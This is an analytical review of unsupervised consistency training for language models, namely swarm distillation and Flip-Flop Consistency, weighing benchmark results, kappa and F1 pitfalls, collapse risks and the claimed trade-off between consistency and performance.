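| ANLI R1 | 34.6 | 36.1 | 38.4 | 0.221 | 0.145 |
| ANLI R2 | 33.7 | 35.3 | 37.9 | 0.189 | 0.156 |
| ANLI R3 | 34.7 | 33.1 | 34.0 | 0.170 | 0.177 |
| COPA | 78.0 | 82.3 | 82.7 | 0.586 | 0.699 |
| HellaSwag | 27.8 | 32.5 | 34.2 | 0.164 | 0.402 |
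| Story Cloze | 86.5 | 89.6 | 87.3 | 0.765 | 0.862 |
| Winogrande | 50.9 | 51.1 | 52.0 | 0.396 | 0.509 |
| WSC | 69.2 | 69.2 | 58.3 | 0.255 | 0.462 |
| WIC | 50.3 | 50.3 | 55.4 | 0.398 | 0.517 |

Swarm distillation beat the base model on nine of the 11 datasets, by the team's count. Mean ensemble accuracy rose from 52.4% to 54.8%. Median accuracy rose on eight datasets, stayed the same on COPA, and fell on CB and WSC. Training on the test questions, still without labels, gave similar results.

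Some of the nine gains are weak evidence. CB has fewer than 60 test questions, so one question is worth about 1.8 points. Two extra correct answers across the three runs would produce its average gain of 1.2 points. The largest gain is on RTE, but the team tuned its training settings on the same labelled RTE questions it used for the test. On several other datasets, T0-3B started close to random guessing and remained not far above it. On ANLI R1, for example, where guessing among three labels would score about 33%, accuracy rose from 34.6% to 38.4%.

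T0-11B, the larger version, gained on all four datasets the team tried:

| Dataset | T0-11B ensemble | After swarm distillation | T0-11B median | After swarm distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 83.8 | 86.6 | 82.0 | 85.0 |
| HellaSwag | 34.4 | 45.0 | 33.6 | 43.0 |
| WIC | 57.2 | 62.1 | 56.8 | 60.7 |
| WSC | 63.5 | 65.4 | 62.5 | 62.0 |

The team did not tune any settings for this model, so the objection to the RTE result for T0-3B does not apply to these gains. But each figure comes from a single run, and the gain on WSC is two questions out of 104. The 10.6-point gain on HellaSwag is much harder to attribute to chance, since that test has about 10,000 questions.

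### The average itself improved

Moving every prompt to T0-3B's original average answer cannot explain most of these gains. On RTE, the base model had a median accuracy of 64.1% and an ensemble accuracy of 64.6%, so a typical prompt could gain only about half a point that way. After training, the median was 73.9% and the ensemble accuracy was 75.2%, so the average answer had itself become more accurate.

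The same comparison gives the wrong prediction for WSC. The original average was almost five points more accurate than the median prompt, so training should have raised median accuracy. Instead, median accuracy fell from 64.4% to 59.3%.

Both results are compatible with the proof, which describes the direction of each update but not where a long series of updates ends. The targets change as the model does, and they improved on RTE but got worse on WSC.

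Further experiments suggest that the model learned something that applied across questions. Zhou and colleagues trained T0-3B on questions from MNLI, another dataset about whether one statement follows from another, and then tested it on RTE. It scored 75.5%, slightly more than after training on RTE's own questions. Training on QNLI, a related dataset, gave 72.9%. On WIC and ANLI R2, training on ten unlabelled examples produced a large part of the gain. Correcting the answers to those ten by a pooled vote could not by itself have improved the answers to hundreds of other questions. On COPA and ANLI R2, the benefit levelled off at about four prompts.

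### Accuracy and kappa

Kappa rose on eight of the 11 datasets, and mean kappa rose from 0.384 to 0.440. Ensemble accuracy also rose on six of those eight. It fell by 10.9 points on WSC, where kappa rose from 0.255 to 0.462, and fell slightly on ANLI R3, where kappa rose slightly. On the other three datasets, CB, ANLI R1 and ANLI R2, kappa fell while accuracy rose. The largest accuracy gain, on RTE, came with almost no change in kappa.

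Across the 11 datasets, the correlation between the change in kappa and the change in ensemble accuracy is about −0.2, or about +0.2 without WSC. With so few datasets, neither figure is clearly different from zero.

Kappa is low when one answer dominates, so it can fall even when just as many answers match. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this effect can be with the two-rater version of kappa. Two vets agreed on 53 of 60 dogs' eyes, but nearly all the agreements were on one of the two verdicts, and kappa was 0.18. When the researchers made the two verdicts about equally common and kept the number of agreements at 53, kappa was 0.77.

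The fall in kappa on ANLI R1 could be an effect of this kind. If T0-3B had predicted the three labels equally often, its kappa of 0.221 would correspond to a P_o of 0.48. If the trained model then predicted one label 60% of the time and the other two 20% each, its lower kappa of 0.145 would correspond to a higher P_o of 0.52. Zhou and colleagues report only kappa, so their results do not show whether raw agreement rose or fell on the three datasets where kappa dropped.

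On WSC, accuracy fell while kappa rose. Kappa corrects for the agreement that a shift towards one label would produce by chance, so the prompts came to agree more than such a shift would explain.

### How much came from agreement?

Unlike plain fine-tuning, swarm distillation pushes the model's answers to agree across prompts, shows it many examples of the task and has it practise answering in the required form. The self-distillation control keeps the last two features but uses each prompt's own prediction as its target.

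On some datasets, the control, self-distillation, produced most of the gain. On HellaSwag, accuracy was 27.8% for the base model, 32.5% with self-distillation and 34.2% with swarm distillation, so 4.7 of the 6.4 points came without training any prompt towards other prompts' answers. On COPA, it was 4.3 of the 4.7 points. On Story Cloze, self-distillation did better than swarm distillation. But on RTE and WIC, self-distillation barely improved accuracy, and swarm distillation scored 10.3 and 5.1 points higher than self-distillation.

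Self-distillation gained an average of 1.3 points across all 11 datasets, and swarm distillation gained 2.4. Without WSC, the average gains were 1.5 and 3.7. Learning from other prompts seems to have contributed a real part of the improvement, though it also caused the one large loss, on WSC.

It may seem odd that a prompt can learn anything from its own prediction. The loss formula gives a likely reason. Let Z be the total probability that the model gives to all the permitted answers, with the rest going to other text. In self-distillation the target for each answer is p(y)/Z, and the gradient of the loss is

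−Σ (p(y)/Z) ∇log p(y) = −∇Z/Z = −∇log Z.

Apart from random noise in training, self-distillation therefore doesn't directly push the model towards any one permitted answer over the others. It trains the model to write one of them instead of something else. Swarm distillation includes the same term plus the pull towards the average, so comparing the two methods is a fair way to isolate the effect of the pull.

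This effect should matter most when the answers are long, because the model could write many similar sentences instead. Self-distillation gained between 3.1 and 4.7 points on COPA, HellaSwag and Story Cloze, where the answers are continuations of a text, and no more than 1.6 points on any other dataset. Much of the improvement on text completion therefore probably came from adapting to the form of the answers.

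The control does not completely separate the prompts. They all train the same weights, so training on one prompt can still change the model's answers under the others.

### Why the loss is lowest at collapse

The cross-entropy loss increases with both the student's distance from its target and the target's uncertainty. If every prompt gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3, the prompts agree, but the loss is still 0.61. If every prompt gives "yes" 0.99, the loss is about 0.06. The loss approaches zero only when all the prompts give the same label with near certainty.

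A model would reach that minimum if it were certain of the right answer to every question, but also if it answered "yes" to everything. The constant answer is probably much easier to reach, because the model only has to raise the same label's probability for every input.

Stopping the gradient removes one route to this state, because training can no longer lower the loss directly by making the targets more extreme. Zhou and colleagues also cite evidence from image recognition that a stopped gradient helps prevent collapse. Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, trained a network to represent two altered copies of a photograph in similar ways. A classifier built on these representations was 67.7% accurate with the stopped gradient and 0.1% accurate without it, no better than guessing among 1,000 categories.

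That evidence transfers poorly to swarm distillation. The image network had an extra module, called a predictor, that processed only one of the two copies at a time. When Chen and He removed the predictor and kept the stopped gradient, accuracy was again 0.1%. Without the predictor, if each copy is the target for the other and their similarity measure is used, stopping the gradient halves the size of each update without changing its direction. *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022) also found that designs that treat both copies alike collapse with or without a predictor. Swarm distillation treats its prompts alike and has no predictor.

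The parallel is inexact, because stopping the gradient of a cross-entropy loss does change the direction of the update. A newer paper, *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (2026), also reports a contrary result, in which a stopped gradient kept a small classifier of handwritten digits from collapsing late in training, even though the same extra module processed both sides.

Swarm distillation's own results are more direct evidence. Zhou and colleagues tested versions that removed LoRA, the kappa rule, or both, and kept the stopped gradient in every version. The table shows ensemble accuracy on four of the 11 datasets and the mean over all 11.

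| Version | RTE | CB | WSC | WIC | Mean of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0-3B, untrained | 64.6 | 46.4 | 69.2 | 50.3 | 52.4 |
| All weights trained, no kappa rule | 59.6 | 8.9 | 36.5 | 50.0 | 39.7 |
| LoRA, no kappa rule | 54.0 | 44.6 | 36.5 | 50.0 | 49.3 |
| All weights trained, kappa rule | 75.8 | 35.7 | 71.2 | 54.6 | 53.7 |
| LoRA and kappa rule | 75.2 | 47.6 | 58.3 | 55.4 | 54.8 |

With neither safeguard, accuracy fell on every dataset, and the team found that the model had collapsed on almost all of them. Many of the scores are what a model would get by giving the same answer every time. The 8.9% accuracy on CB is consistent with always choosing a rare label, and the model scored about one third on each round of ANLI.

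LoRA made collapse less common but did not prevent it. Without the kappa rule, the LoRA version was on average 3.1 points less accurate than the base model. On RTE it scored 54.0%, so the entire 10.6-point gain there depended on stopping training at the right moment. The kappa rule made a larger difference than LoRA, and it alone raised mean accuracy above the base model's even when training changed all the weights.

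### The failure on WSC

WSC is the one dataset where the complete method greatly reduced accuracy. Accuracy varied little across the three runs, and training on the test questions led to a similar 57.7%, so the loss did not come from a single bad run. The trained model did not give the same answer to every question, since that would score 36.5% or 63.5% depending on the label, but it was less accurate than always giving the more common label.

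Zhou and colleagues conclude that training improved the model on WSC partway through, but that they then selected a bad checkpoint using kappa. When they used labels to pick the most accurate checkpoint instead, that checkpoint beat T0-3B on all 11 datasets, including WSC. On most datasets, the checkpoint they selected using kappa was nearly as accurate as the best one.

The test behind this explanation favours the method, because the team used the same questions to choose the best checkpoint and to measure its accuracy. WSC has only 104 questions, so the best of many checkpoints could beat the base model, T0-3B, partly by luck. Training also starts from a model that behaves exactly like T0-3B, so early checkpoints should score about the same as it does, whatever happens later. A separate set of labelled questions would have given a stricter test.

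The ablation offers some independent support. When training changed all the weights, the kappa rule selected a checkpoint that scored 71.2% on WSC, two points above the base model, T0-3B. The same loss can therefore produce a checkpoint at least as accurate as the base model, although the two-point gain again amounts to only two questions.

Kappa's sensitivity to label balance may also have affected the results on WSC. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2025) describes this sensitivity as the prevalence paradox. Choosing checkpoints for high kappa may favour those with balanced predictions, and the correct answers on WSC are not balanced. Zhou and colleagues did not test this.

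Even if a poor choice of checkpoint caused the failure, it still counts against swarm distillation as an unsupervised method. Someone without labels has to choose a checkpoint by kappa or a similar rule, and on WSC kappa nearly doubled as the model got worse. Zhou and colleagues suggest using a few labelled examples to choose the checkpoint, which would probably help, but the method would then no longer be unsupervised.

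## Later tests of averaging, and the reported loss of performance

Swarm distillation made T0 more accurate on most datasets in 2022, but it has since gained a reputation for improving consistency while reducing performance. The usual source for this claim is *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024). The paper tested the method on Meta's Llama-2-chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using open-ended requests instead of questions with a few fixed labels.

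### Scoring open-ended answers

Cao and colleagues built a benchmark of 100 requests, each with its original wording and ten paraphrases. GPT-4 wrote the paraphrases, and people checked and corrected them. One request asks whether an email with the subject line "Dermatologists don't like her!" is spam. Llama-2-7B-chat answered that the email was probably spam when given the original wording, but that it was not spam when given a paraphrase.

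Most of the requests have no single correct answer, so the benchmark uses a win rate. GPT-4 Turbo compares the model's answer with its own and estimates the probability that the model's answer is better. A win rate of 50% would mean the two are equally good. The spam request scored 99.2% under the original wording and 0.05% under the paraphrase.

A win rate differs from accuracy because a correct answer can lose on style or detail. The benchmark reports the standard deviation of the win rate across the eleven wordings. This shows how much answer quality varies, but it doesn't directly measure agreement, because two answers that contradict each other can have the same win rate.

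### Training without labels to choose from

The team trained on 10,000 unlabelled requests and their paraphrases. As in 2022, they used the model's output for one wording as the target for another and trained only a LoRA correction.

Fleiss' kappa needs a fixed set of labels, so the team had to find another way to decide when to stop. Let S_ij be the average log-probability per token that the model gives to answer j after wording i. The stopping rule uses

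C = average over j of √[(1/N) Σ_i (S_ij − S̄_j)²],

where N is the number of wordings and S̄_j is the mean of S_ij over them. C is zero if each answer is equally likely under every wording. It fell at first and then rose, and the team kept the checkpoint where the rise began.

This rule needs no labels, but unlike kappa, it does not protect against collapse. A model that completely ignored the request would have a C of zero, the best possible value. The trained models' win rates stayed fairly close to the original ones, so they did not collapse in this way.

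### Lower scores and slightly less spread

| Model | Average of 11 wordings | Original wording | Worst wording | Best wording | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before | 19.52 | 25.61 | 5.42 | 43.54 | 13.32 |
| 7B, after | 19.31 | 18.29 | 3.89 | 40.27 | 12.72 |
| 13B, before | 23.97 | 27.48 | 4.83 | 52.05 | 16.25 |
| 13B, after | 22.09 | 25.90 | 5.99 | 47.78 | 14.30 |
| 70B, before | 29.18 | 32.23 | 9.38 | 54.86 | 15.61 |
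| 70B, after | 26.44 | 29.30 | 7.99 | 50.15 | 14.83 |

The average win rate fell by 0.21, 1.88 and 2.74 points, and the standard deviation by 0.60, 1.95 and 0.78. Later papers cite this trade-off.

Training improved consistency only slightly, reducing the spread across wordings by about 12% at 13B and 5% at the other two sizes. The spread narrowed mostly because scores on the best wordings fell, and the worst wording improved only at 13B. At 70B, the average score fell by 9% and the spread by only 5%, so the spread grew relative to the average.

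Before training, the 7B model scored 25.6% on the original wordings and, by subtraction, about 18.9% on the paraphrases. Afterwards it scored 18.3% and 19.4%, so the original wordings had lost their advantage, as one would expect if the wordings were converging. The larger models show no such convergence. At 70B, scores on both fell by about 3 points, and the original wordings' lead barely changed, from about 3.3 points to 3.1. At 13B, the lead grew slightly. The larger models seem to have become worse on all wordings alike, which doesn't look like a result of making the wordings agree.

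Cao and colleagues report no error bars, saying their main aim was to build a benchmark. The spread of the scores gives a rough idea of the noise. If a request's eleven scores vary by about 15 points, their average is uncertain by about 15/√11 ≈ 4.5 points, and the average over 100 requests by about 0.45 points. The difference between two such averages is uncertain by about 0.6 points. By this estimate, the loss at 7B could easily be chance, while the other two losses are too large to be explained by chance. But the estimate leaves out variation between training runs, which could be larger.

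A stricter test would measure the noise directly. *Phantom Gains* (2026), an audit of models that train on their own answers to mathematics problems, did this by evaluating the untrained model 11 times. It counted a problem as improved only if the trained model's success rate was significantly higher than the untrained model's. As a check, it treated each of the 11 evaluations in turn as though it came from a trained model, and found no improvements.

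### Was the average answer worse?

The same study also tested a form of averaging that it calls voting. The method runs the model on every wording, averages the probabilities for the next token, adds a token to the answer and repeats. Every wording then gets the same answer, so the spread is zero.

| Model | Average wording | Pooled answer | After swarm distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 19.52 | 22.35 (+2.83) | 19.31 (−0.21) |
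| 13B | 23.97 | 17.26 (−6.71) | 22.09 (−1.88) |
| 70B | 29.18 | 31.36 (+2.18) | 26.44 (−2.74) |

Swarm distillation trains the model's prediction on every prompt towards the average prediction, so the pooled answer's score roughly indicates how good the training target is. At 13B, the pooled answer scored much lower than the average wording, so moving towards it should lower the score. At 7B and 70B, the pooled answer scored higher than the average wording, but training failed to capture the gain. The loss at 13B may therefore have come from a bad target, and the loss at 70B from a failure to reach a good one, though this is an inference from the scores that Cao and colleagues do not make.

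There is a reason to hold it loosely. Voting averages the wordings token by token with equal weights, and can splice together parts of different answers. Swarm distillation trains on whole answers. Let q_i(y) be the probability that the base model gives answer y under wording i, and let w(y) be that answer's win rate. A model that had learned the average of K wordings perfectly would have an expected win rate of

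Σ_y [(1/K) Σ_i q_i(y)] w(y) = (1/K) Σ_i [Σ_y q_i(y) w(y)].

The right side is the average win rate before training. So if the model samples its answers at random from these probabilities, perfect averaging would make the wordings equally good without changing the average score. On short-answer tasks, the model instead picks the most probable label, so averaging can change the score.

On this account, perfect averaging cannot explain the loss, so something else about the training must have caused it. Cao and colleagues suggest that the model overfitted to its own answers, which may be noisier or worse than the data it originally learned from. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) provides some support from another field. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model became worse on two versions of a programming test after training on its own unfiltered answers. When the model first checked its answers and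 kept only those that passed, the same kind of training improved it.

If that explanation is correct, agreement between wordings may have contributed little to the loss. A self-distillation control like the one from 2022 could have tested this, but the 2024 experiment did not include one.

### A second test on the same requests

In *Same Question, Different Words*, Fu and Barez (2025) used a version of the method as a baseline for their own technique and tested it on the same benchmark, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They compared it with models they had fine-tuned on good example answers, so the starting point was not an untouched chat model. Their version trains the model to answer a single paraphrase of a request the same way it answered the original, which is closer to copying the answer to one wording than to averaging the answers to many.

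| Model | Average, fine-tuned only | Average, consistency-trained | Worst wording | Best wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 15.39 | 11.64 | 1.44 → 3.09 | 47.24 → 37.76 |
| Mistral 7B | 12.62 | 10.50 | 0.01 → 1.00 | 43.62 → 42.85 |
| Llama 2 13B (40 requests) | 13.24 | 12.99 | 0.04 → 1.36 | 37.03 → 39.73 |

The average was again lower for all three models, and the worst wording was slightly better each time. This looks more like a real trade-off than the 2024 results do, especially for Llama 3 8B.

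Fu and Barez also report no error bars, but two of their results suggest how large the noise may be. Their technique has an average win rate of 15.48 on Llama 3 8B in the main results and 17.94 in a later comparison of its variants. If the settings were the same, results for one method can vary by about 2.5 points, which is more than the loss for Mistral 7B or Llama 2 13B and close to the largest loss in the 2024 study.

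They also ran six standard benchmarks with known answers and found almost no loss. Average accuracy was 60.15% for the consistency-trained Llama 3 8B and 59.86% for the fine-tuned one. For Mistral 7B, the corresponding figures were 58.29% and 58.72%. The largest difference on any single benchmark was 1.45 points. Consistency training may therefore have made the models' open-ended answers less appealing to the judge while leaving their knowledge mostly intact.

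### Agreement that did not rise

Citing the 2024 study, Hejabi and colleagues say that swarm distillation improves consistency but lowers performance. When they reran the method on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, they found the reverse on average: agreement (P_o) fell by 0.38 points and mean F1 rose by 1.40. They used the same 11 datasets as Zhou and colleagues, with four to 15 prompts for each.

| Dataset | Mean F1 before | Mean F1 after | P_o before | P_o after |
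|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI R1 | 39.23 | 38.77 | 52.29 | 50.91 |
| ANLI R2 | 32.31 | 32.06 | 52.80 | 50.63 |
| ANLI R3 | 31.02 | 30.95 | 52.84 | 50.49 |
| CB | 31.70 | 34.32 | 46.73 | 40.78 |
| RTE | 77.90 | 78.34 | 85.08 | 86.94 |
| COPA | 81.73 | 81.35 | 81.54 | 80.93 |
| HellaSwag | 35.43 | 34.92 | 50.89 | 50.97 |
| Story Cloze | 85.35 | 84.69 | 85.24 | 85.23 |
| WSC | 42.39 | 46.06 | 74.29 | 68.58 |
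| Winogrande | 54.43 | 62.30 | 68.87 | 75.22 |
| WIC | 11.45 | 14.57 | 85.00 | 90.73 |

Only HellaSwag shows the supposed trade-off, with agreement up 0.08 points and F1 down 0.51. On five datasets both measures fell, so greater agreement can't explain the lower F1 there.

The method worked as intended on Winogrande, where F1 rose by 7.87 points and agreement by 6.35 on a test of 1,267 questions. Winogrande accounts for half of the total F1 gain, and without it the average gain is 0.75 points. On WSC, F1 rose by 3.67 points while agreement fell by 5.71, the reverse of the 2022 result, and the prompts' F1 scores moved further apart. The new WSC test has only 95 questions, and Hejabi and colleagues do not report how much results vary between training runs, so the gain may be partly luck.

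Checkpoints were selected by F1 on labelled validation questions, which probably affected these results. This rule limits losses of F1, because it can select an early checkpoint that differs little from the base model, but it does not limit losses of agreement. All six losses of F1 are smaller than 0.7 points, which is consistent with this explanation. A later checkpoint might have had higher agreement and lower F1, but it would not have been selected.

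The 2022 results for T0 didn't show whether raw agreement fell along with kappa on CB, ANLI R1 and ANLI R2. With Qwen, raw agreement fell on all three. Because the models differ, this doesn't prove the same happened with T0, but it makes a real loss of agreement more plausible.

### How much the trade-off rests on

The four tests differ in almost everything that could affect the result.

| Test | Models | Task | Performance | Consistency | Choice of checkpoint |
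|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | T0, 3B and 11B | Two to four labels | Accuracy | Fleiss' kappa | Kappa, no labels |
| Cao and colleagues | Llama-2-chat, 7B to 70B | Open-ended requests | Win rate | Spread of win rates | C, no labels |
| Fu and Barez | Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Llama 2 13B | Open-ended requests | Win rate | Best and worst wording | One pass through the data |
| Hejabi and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 3B | Two to four labels | Mean F1 | P_o | F1 on labelled questions |

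The performance losses are concentrated in the two tests with open-ended requests, so the kind of task is a plausible cause. A long answer can get worse in many ways that a choice between two labels would not show. But those tests also used different models and stopping rules, and no two tests differ in only one of these factors.

The evidence for the reported loss of performance is thin, though later work repeats the claim without qualification. It consists mainly of losses of 1.88 and 2.74 points in two Llama 2 models, measured on 100 requests without error bars. Fu and Barez add some support, but they used the same requests and a modified method. None of these losses is in accuracy. On tasks with known answers, the clearest case of accuracy falling while prompts agreed more is still WSC in 2022, where a different checkpoint might have avoided the loss.

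## Training every prompt towards the majority answer

Swarm distillation trains the model's prediction on every prompt towards the average prediction, so a few very confident predictions can outweigh the rest. Flip-Flop Consistency (F2C), which Hejabi and colleagues introduced in 2025 and published in its final form in July 2026, uses a majority vote instead. It trains only on questions where more than half of the prompts produce the same answer, and moves the predictions on the other prompts towards that answer, however confident those predictions were.

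The team tested F2C on the 11 datasets that Zhou and colleagues used in 2022. They trained two models with 3 billion parameters each, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Both F1 and agreement rose in 18 of the 22 combinations of model and dataset.

### The vote and the loss

Each training question goes through five steps:

1. Run the model on the question under every prompt, and score each label by the average log-probability of its tokens. The prompt votes for the label with the highest score.
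2. Look for a label with more than half of the votes. If there is none, skip the question.
3. Train every prompt to write the majority answer, including the prompts that already voted for it.
4. For each prompt that voted with the majority, compute a margin, which is the majority label's score minus the score of the runner-up. If the vote is unanimous and the median margin reaches a set threshold, all the prompts count as confident. Otherwise, only the few with the largest margins do, and the remaining group contains both weak supporters and dissenters.
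5. Pull the confident prompts' predictions towards their own average, and pull the remaining prompts' predictions towards that same average.

For a question with V prompts, a confident group T and a remaining group S, the loss is

L = λ (1/V) Σ_v ℓ_v + β JSD(T) + w (1/|S|) Σ_s KL(q_s ‖ q̄_T).

Here ℓ_v is the negative log-probability of the majority answer under prompt v, JSD(T) is the Jensen–Shannon divergence among the confident prompts, q_s is the prediction of a remaining prompt, and q̄_T is the average prediction of the confident prompts. The first term, the majority loss, is ordinary cross-entropy with the majority answer as a pseudo-label.

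The constants λ and β stay fixed during training, but w changes from question to question:

w = f_min + (f_max − f_min) σ(Δ/t).

Δ is the gap between the two groups' average scores for the majority answer, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The pull on the remaining prompts is therefore strongest when the majority answer scores much higher on the confident prompts. If all the prompts are confident, S is empty and the last term disappears.

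### One question under five prompts

Suppose five prompts ask the same question from RTE, a dataset in which the model decides whether one statement follows from another. All five use "yes" and "no" as the answer choices, and the model gives no probability to any other answer.

| Prompt | Probability of "yes" | Vote | Margin | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | yes | 2.20 | confident |
| B | 0.8 | yes | 1.39 | confident |
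| C | 0.7 | yes | 0.85 | confident |
| D | 0.6 | yes | 0.41 | remaining |
| E | 0.2 | no | none | remaining |

"Yes" has four of the five votes, so it becomes the pseudo-label. Hejabi and colleagues' settings for RTE allow at most three confident prompts, so D goes in the remaining group even though its answer was also "Yes".

- The average of −ln P("yes") over the five prompts is 0.56. With λ = 0.4, the majority loss contributes 0.22.
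- The confident group's average probability of "yes" is 0.8. The KL divergence from that average is 0.10 for D and 0.83 for E, with a mean of 0.47. The groups' scores differ by 0.83, so with f_min = 0.05, f_max = 0.35 and t = 2.2, w is 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.59 ≈ 0.23. This term contributes 0.11.
- The Jensen–Shannon divergence among A, B and C is 0.02. With β = 0.35, it contributes less than 0.01.

The total loss is about 0.34, and two thirds of it comes from the majority loss. That term keeps pushing the predictions for every prompt, including A, towards certainty, while the divergence terms only pull the predictions together.

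Training to completion raises accuracy on this question from 80% to 100% if "yes" is correct, but lowers it from 20% to zero if "no" is correct, because only prompt E produced that answer.

Even if the vote had been unanimous, some prompts might not have been confident. If E had given "yes" a probability of 0.7, the median margin would have been 0.85, below the RTE threshold of 1.4. At that threshold, the majority label is about four times as probable as the runner-up under a typical prompt.

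### Results on two models

On average, F2C raised Qwen's mean F1 by 8.94 points and its agreement by 11.62, whereas the swarm distillation rerun had changed both only slightly. For Llama, the average gains were 7.98 points in F1 and 14.21 in agreement.

| Dataset | Qwen F1 | Qwen P_o | Llama F1 | Llama P_o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI R1 | 39.23 → 58.43 | 52.29 → 78.85 | 32.28 → 36.36 | 48.08 → 73.51 |
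| ANLI R2 | 32.31 → 39.58 | 52.80 → 67.64 | 29.43 → 31.48 | 46.78 → 54.40 |
| ANLI R3 | 31.02 → 35.77 | 52.84 → 68.68 | 28.95 → 31.36 | 45.09 → 65.71 |
| CB | 31.70 → 31.81 | 46.73 → 50.26 | 25.00 → 25.22 | 40.03 → 54.42 |
| RTE | 77.90 → 81.55 | 85.08 → 93.40 | 69.41 → 68.80 | 77.46 → 75.82 |
| COPA | 81.73 → 90.84 | 81.54 → 90.71 | 68.21 → 84.35 | 77.64 → 85.11 |
| HellaSwag | 35.43 → 70.28 | 50.89 → 76.97 | 24.16 → 39.64 | 52.28 → 59.17 |
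| Story Cloze | 85.35 → 96.32 | 85.24 → 97.32 | 65.02 → 94.20 | 80.72 → 96.12 |
| WSC | 42.39 → 41.68 | 74.29 → 75.23 | 44.74 → 54.58 | 52.26 → 88.80 |
| Winogrande | 54.43 → 64.98 | 68.87 → 77.30 | 52.23 → 66.75 | 80.90 → 98.91 |
| WIC | 11.45 → 9.99 | 85.00 → 87.01 | 35.36 → 29.80 | 59.48 → 65.07 |

HellaSwag accounts for about a third of Qwen's total F1 gain. Qwen's median gain is 7.27 points, and its average gain without HellaSwag is 6.34. Llama's gains are more uneven, with a median of 4.08 and a maximum of 29.18 on Story Cloze.

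Training also made F1 vary less with the prompt's wording. The standard deviation of F1 across prompts fell by an average of 3.29 points for Qwen and 2.98 for Llama. On Story Cloze, Qwen's fell from 7.78 to 0.46.

On Qwen, datasets with larger gains in agreement also tended to have larger gains in F1, with a correlation of 0.86. On Llama, the correlation was only 0.18. For example, Llama's agreement rose by 36.54 points on WSC and its F1 by 9.84, while on Story Cloze its agreement rose by 15.40 points and its F1 by 29.18.

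### Where agreement rose and F1 fell

Agreement rose while F1 fell in only three of the 22 combinations. For Qwen, agreement rose 0.94 points and F1 fell 0.71 on WSC, while agreement rose 2.01 and F1 fell 1.46 on WIC. For Llama, agreement rose 5.59 points and F1 fell 5.56 on WIC. Llama's F1 also fell on RTE, but so did its agreement.

The WSC loss is too small to mean much on a test of 95 questions. The WIC losses are harder to dismiss, but they may not be losses of accuracy. Hejabi and colleagues describe the scores for their majority labels as "macro/binary F1". Macro F1 averages the scores for all the labels, while binary F1 is the score for only one of them, such as "yes". A macro F1 of 11.45 on a two-label task would mean the model was wrong almost every time, so the WIC scores are almost certainly binary F1.

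Binary F1 can fall sharply while accuracy stays the same. Suppose the correct answer to half the questions is "yes". A prompt that produces "yes" at random half of the time has an accuracy of 50% and an F1 of 50. If it produces "no" every time instead, accuracy stays at 50% but F1 drops to zero. Qwen's low F1 on WIC suggests that most prompts rarely produced "yes", so training towards the majority answer would have made "yes" even rarer.

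The reverse can also happen, and some of Llama's gains may be of this kind. On Winogrande, where the model chooses between two options, its F1 rose to 66.75 and its agreement to 98.91, with a standard deviation of only 0.15 across prompts. If each option is correct half of the time and the F1 is binary, a model that always chose the counted option would have a precision of ½ and a recall of 1, and so an F1 of

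2 × ½ × 1 / (½ + 1) ≈ 66.7%.

That is almost exactly Llama's score. On WSC, assuming the answer to 36.5% of the questions is "yes", a model that always says "yes" would score 53.5, and Llama scored 54.58. Both results could be signs of collapse, but they don't prove it, because a model of this size could plausibly answer two thirds of the Winogrande questions correctly. Accuracy would show whether Llama had collapsed, but the results tables give only F1, its spread and agreement.

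Qwen's gain on Winogrande, like the earlier gain from swarm distillation, could also partly reflect a shift towards one option. But Qwen's agreement there stayed below 78%, so the model had not collapsed completely. Without the two doubtful Llama scores, Llama's average F1 gain is still 7.04 points.

### The majority loss on its own

Hejabi and colleagues also trained Qwen with the majority loss but without the two divergence terms. F1 rose by 8.36 points and agreement by 11.68. The divergence terms therefore added 0.58 points of F1 but did not increase agreement, which they were designed to do. Agreement was higher without them on six of the 11 datasets.

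| Qwen, average over 11 datasets | Change in F1 | Change in P_o | Change in standard deviation of F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swarm distillation | +1.40 | −0.38 | −0.47 |
| Majority loss alone | +8.36 | +11.68 | −3.05 |
| Full F2C | +8.94 | +11.62 | −3.29 |

Even the small F1 advantage is uncertain. More than 40% of it comes from HellaSwag, where the full method scored 2.64 points higher on a test of 600 questions. The team gave the divergence terms very little weight on that dataset, with w at most 0.10 and β at 0.01. Variation between training runs could explain a difference this large, but the results do not include a measure of that variation. In the checklist submitted with the paper (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2026, *Responsible NLP Checklist*), the entry on error bars refers only to the spread across prompts.

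The divergence terms may have contributed little because their weights were small. On six datasets, w could not exceed 0.10, while λ was 1. The formula may also be flawed because it compares probabilities over the model's whole vocabulary, and different prompts can use different words for the same label. If the confident prompts answer "yes" and a remaining prompt is supposed to answer "true", the KL term pulls that prompt towards "yes" while the majority loss pulls it towards "true".

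The comparison with swarm distillation is therefore mainly between two training targets, a single majority label and an average of probabilities. The majority label pushes the model harder. If every prompt gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, the average is also 0.6, so swarm distillation leaves the probabilities unchanged, while the majority loss pushes them all towards 1. Over thousands of questions, this could change the model much more, for better or worse.

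### How good were the majority labels?

Hejabi and colleagues checked the untrained Qwen model's majority answers against the correct labels on their validation questions. They included only the 93.9% of questions that had a strict majority.

| Dataset | Questions with a strict majority | F1 of majority labels | Qwen's test F1 after F2C | Change from base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 97.0% | 92.78 | 90.84 | +9.11 |
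| Story Cloze | 100.0% | 89.18 | 96.32 | +10.97 |
| RTE | 97.0% | 83.10 | 81.55 | +3.65 |
| ANLI R2 | 92.6% | 69.33 | 39.58 | +7.27 |
| ANLI R1 | 93.0% | 66.89 | 58.43 | +19.20 |
| ANLI R3 | 91.6% | 59.34 | 35.77 | +4.75 |
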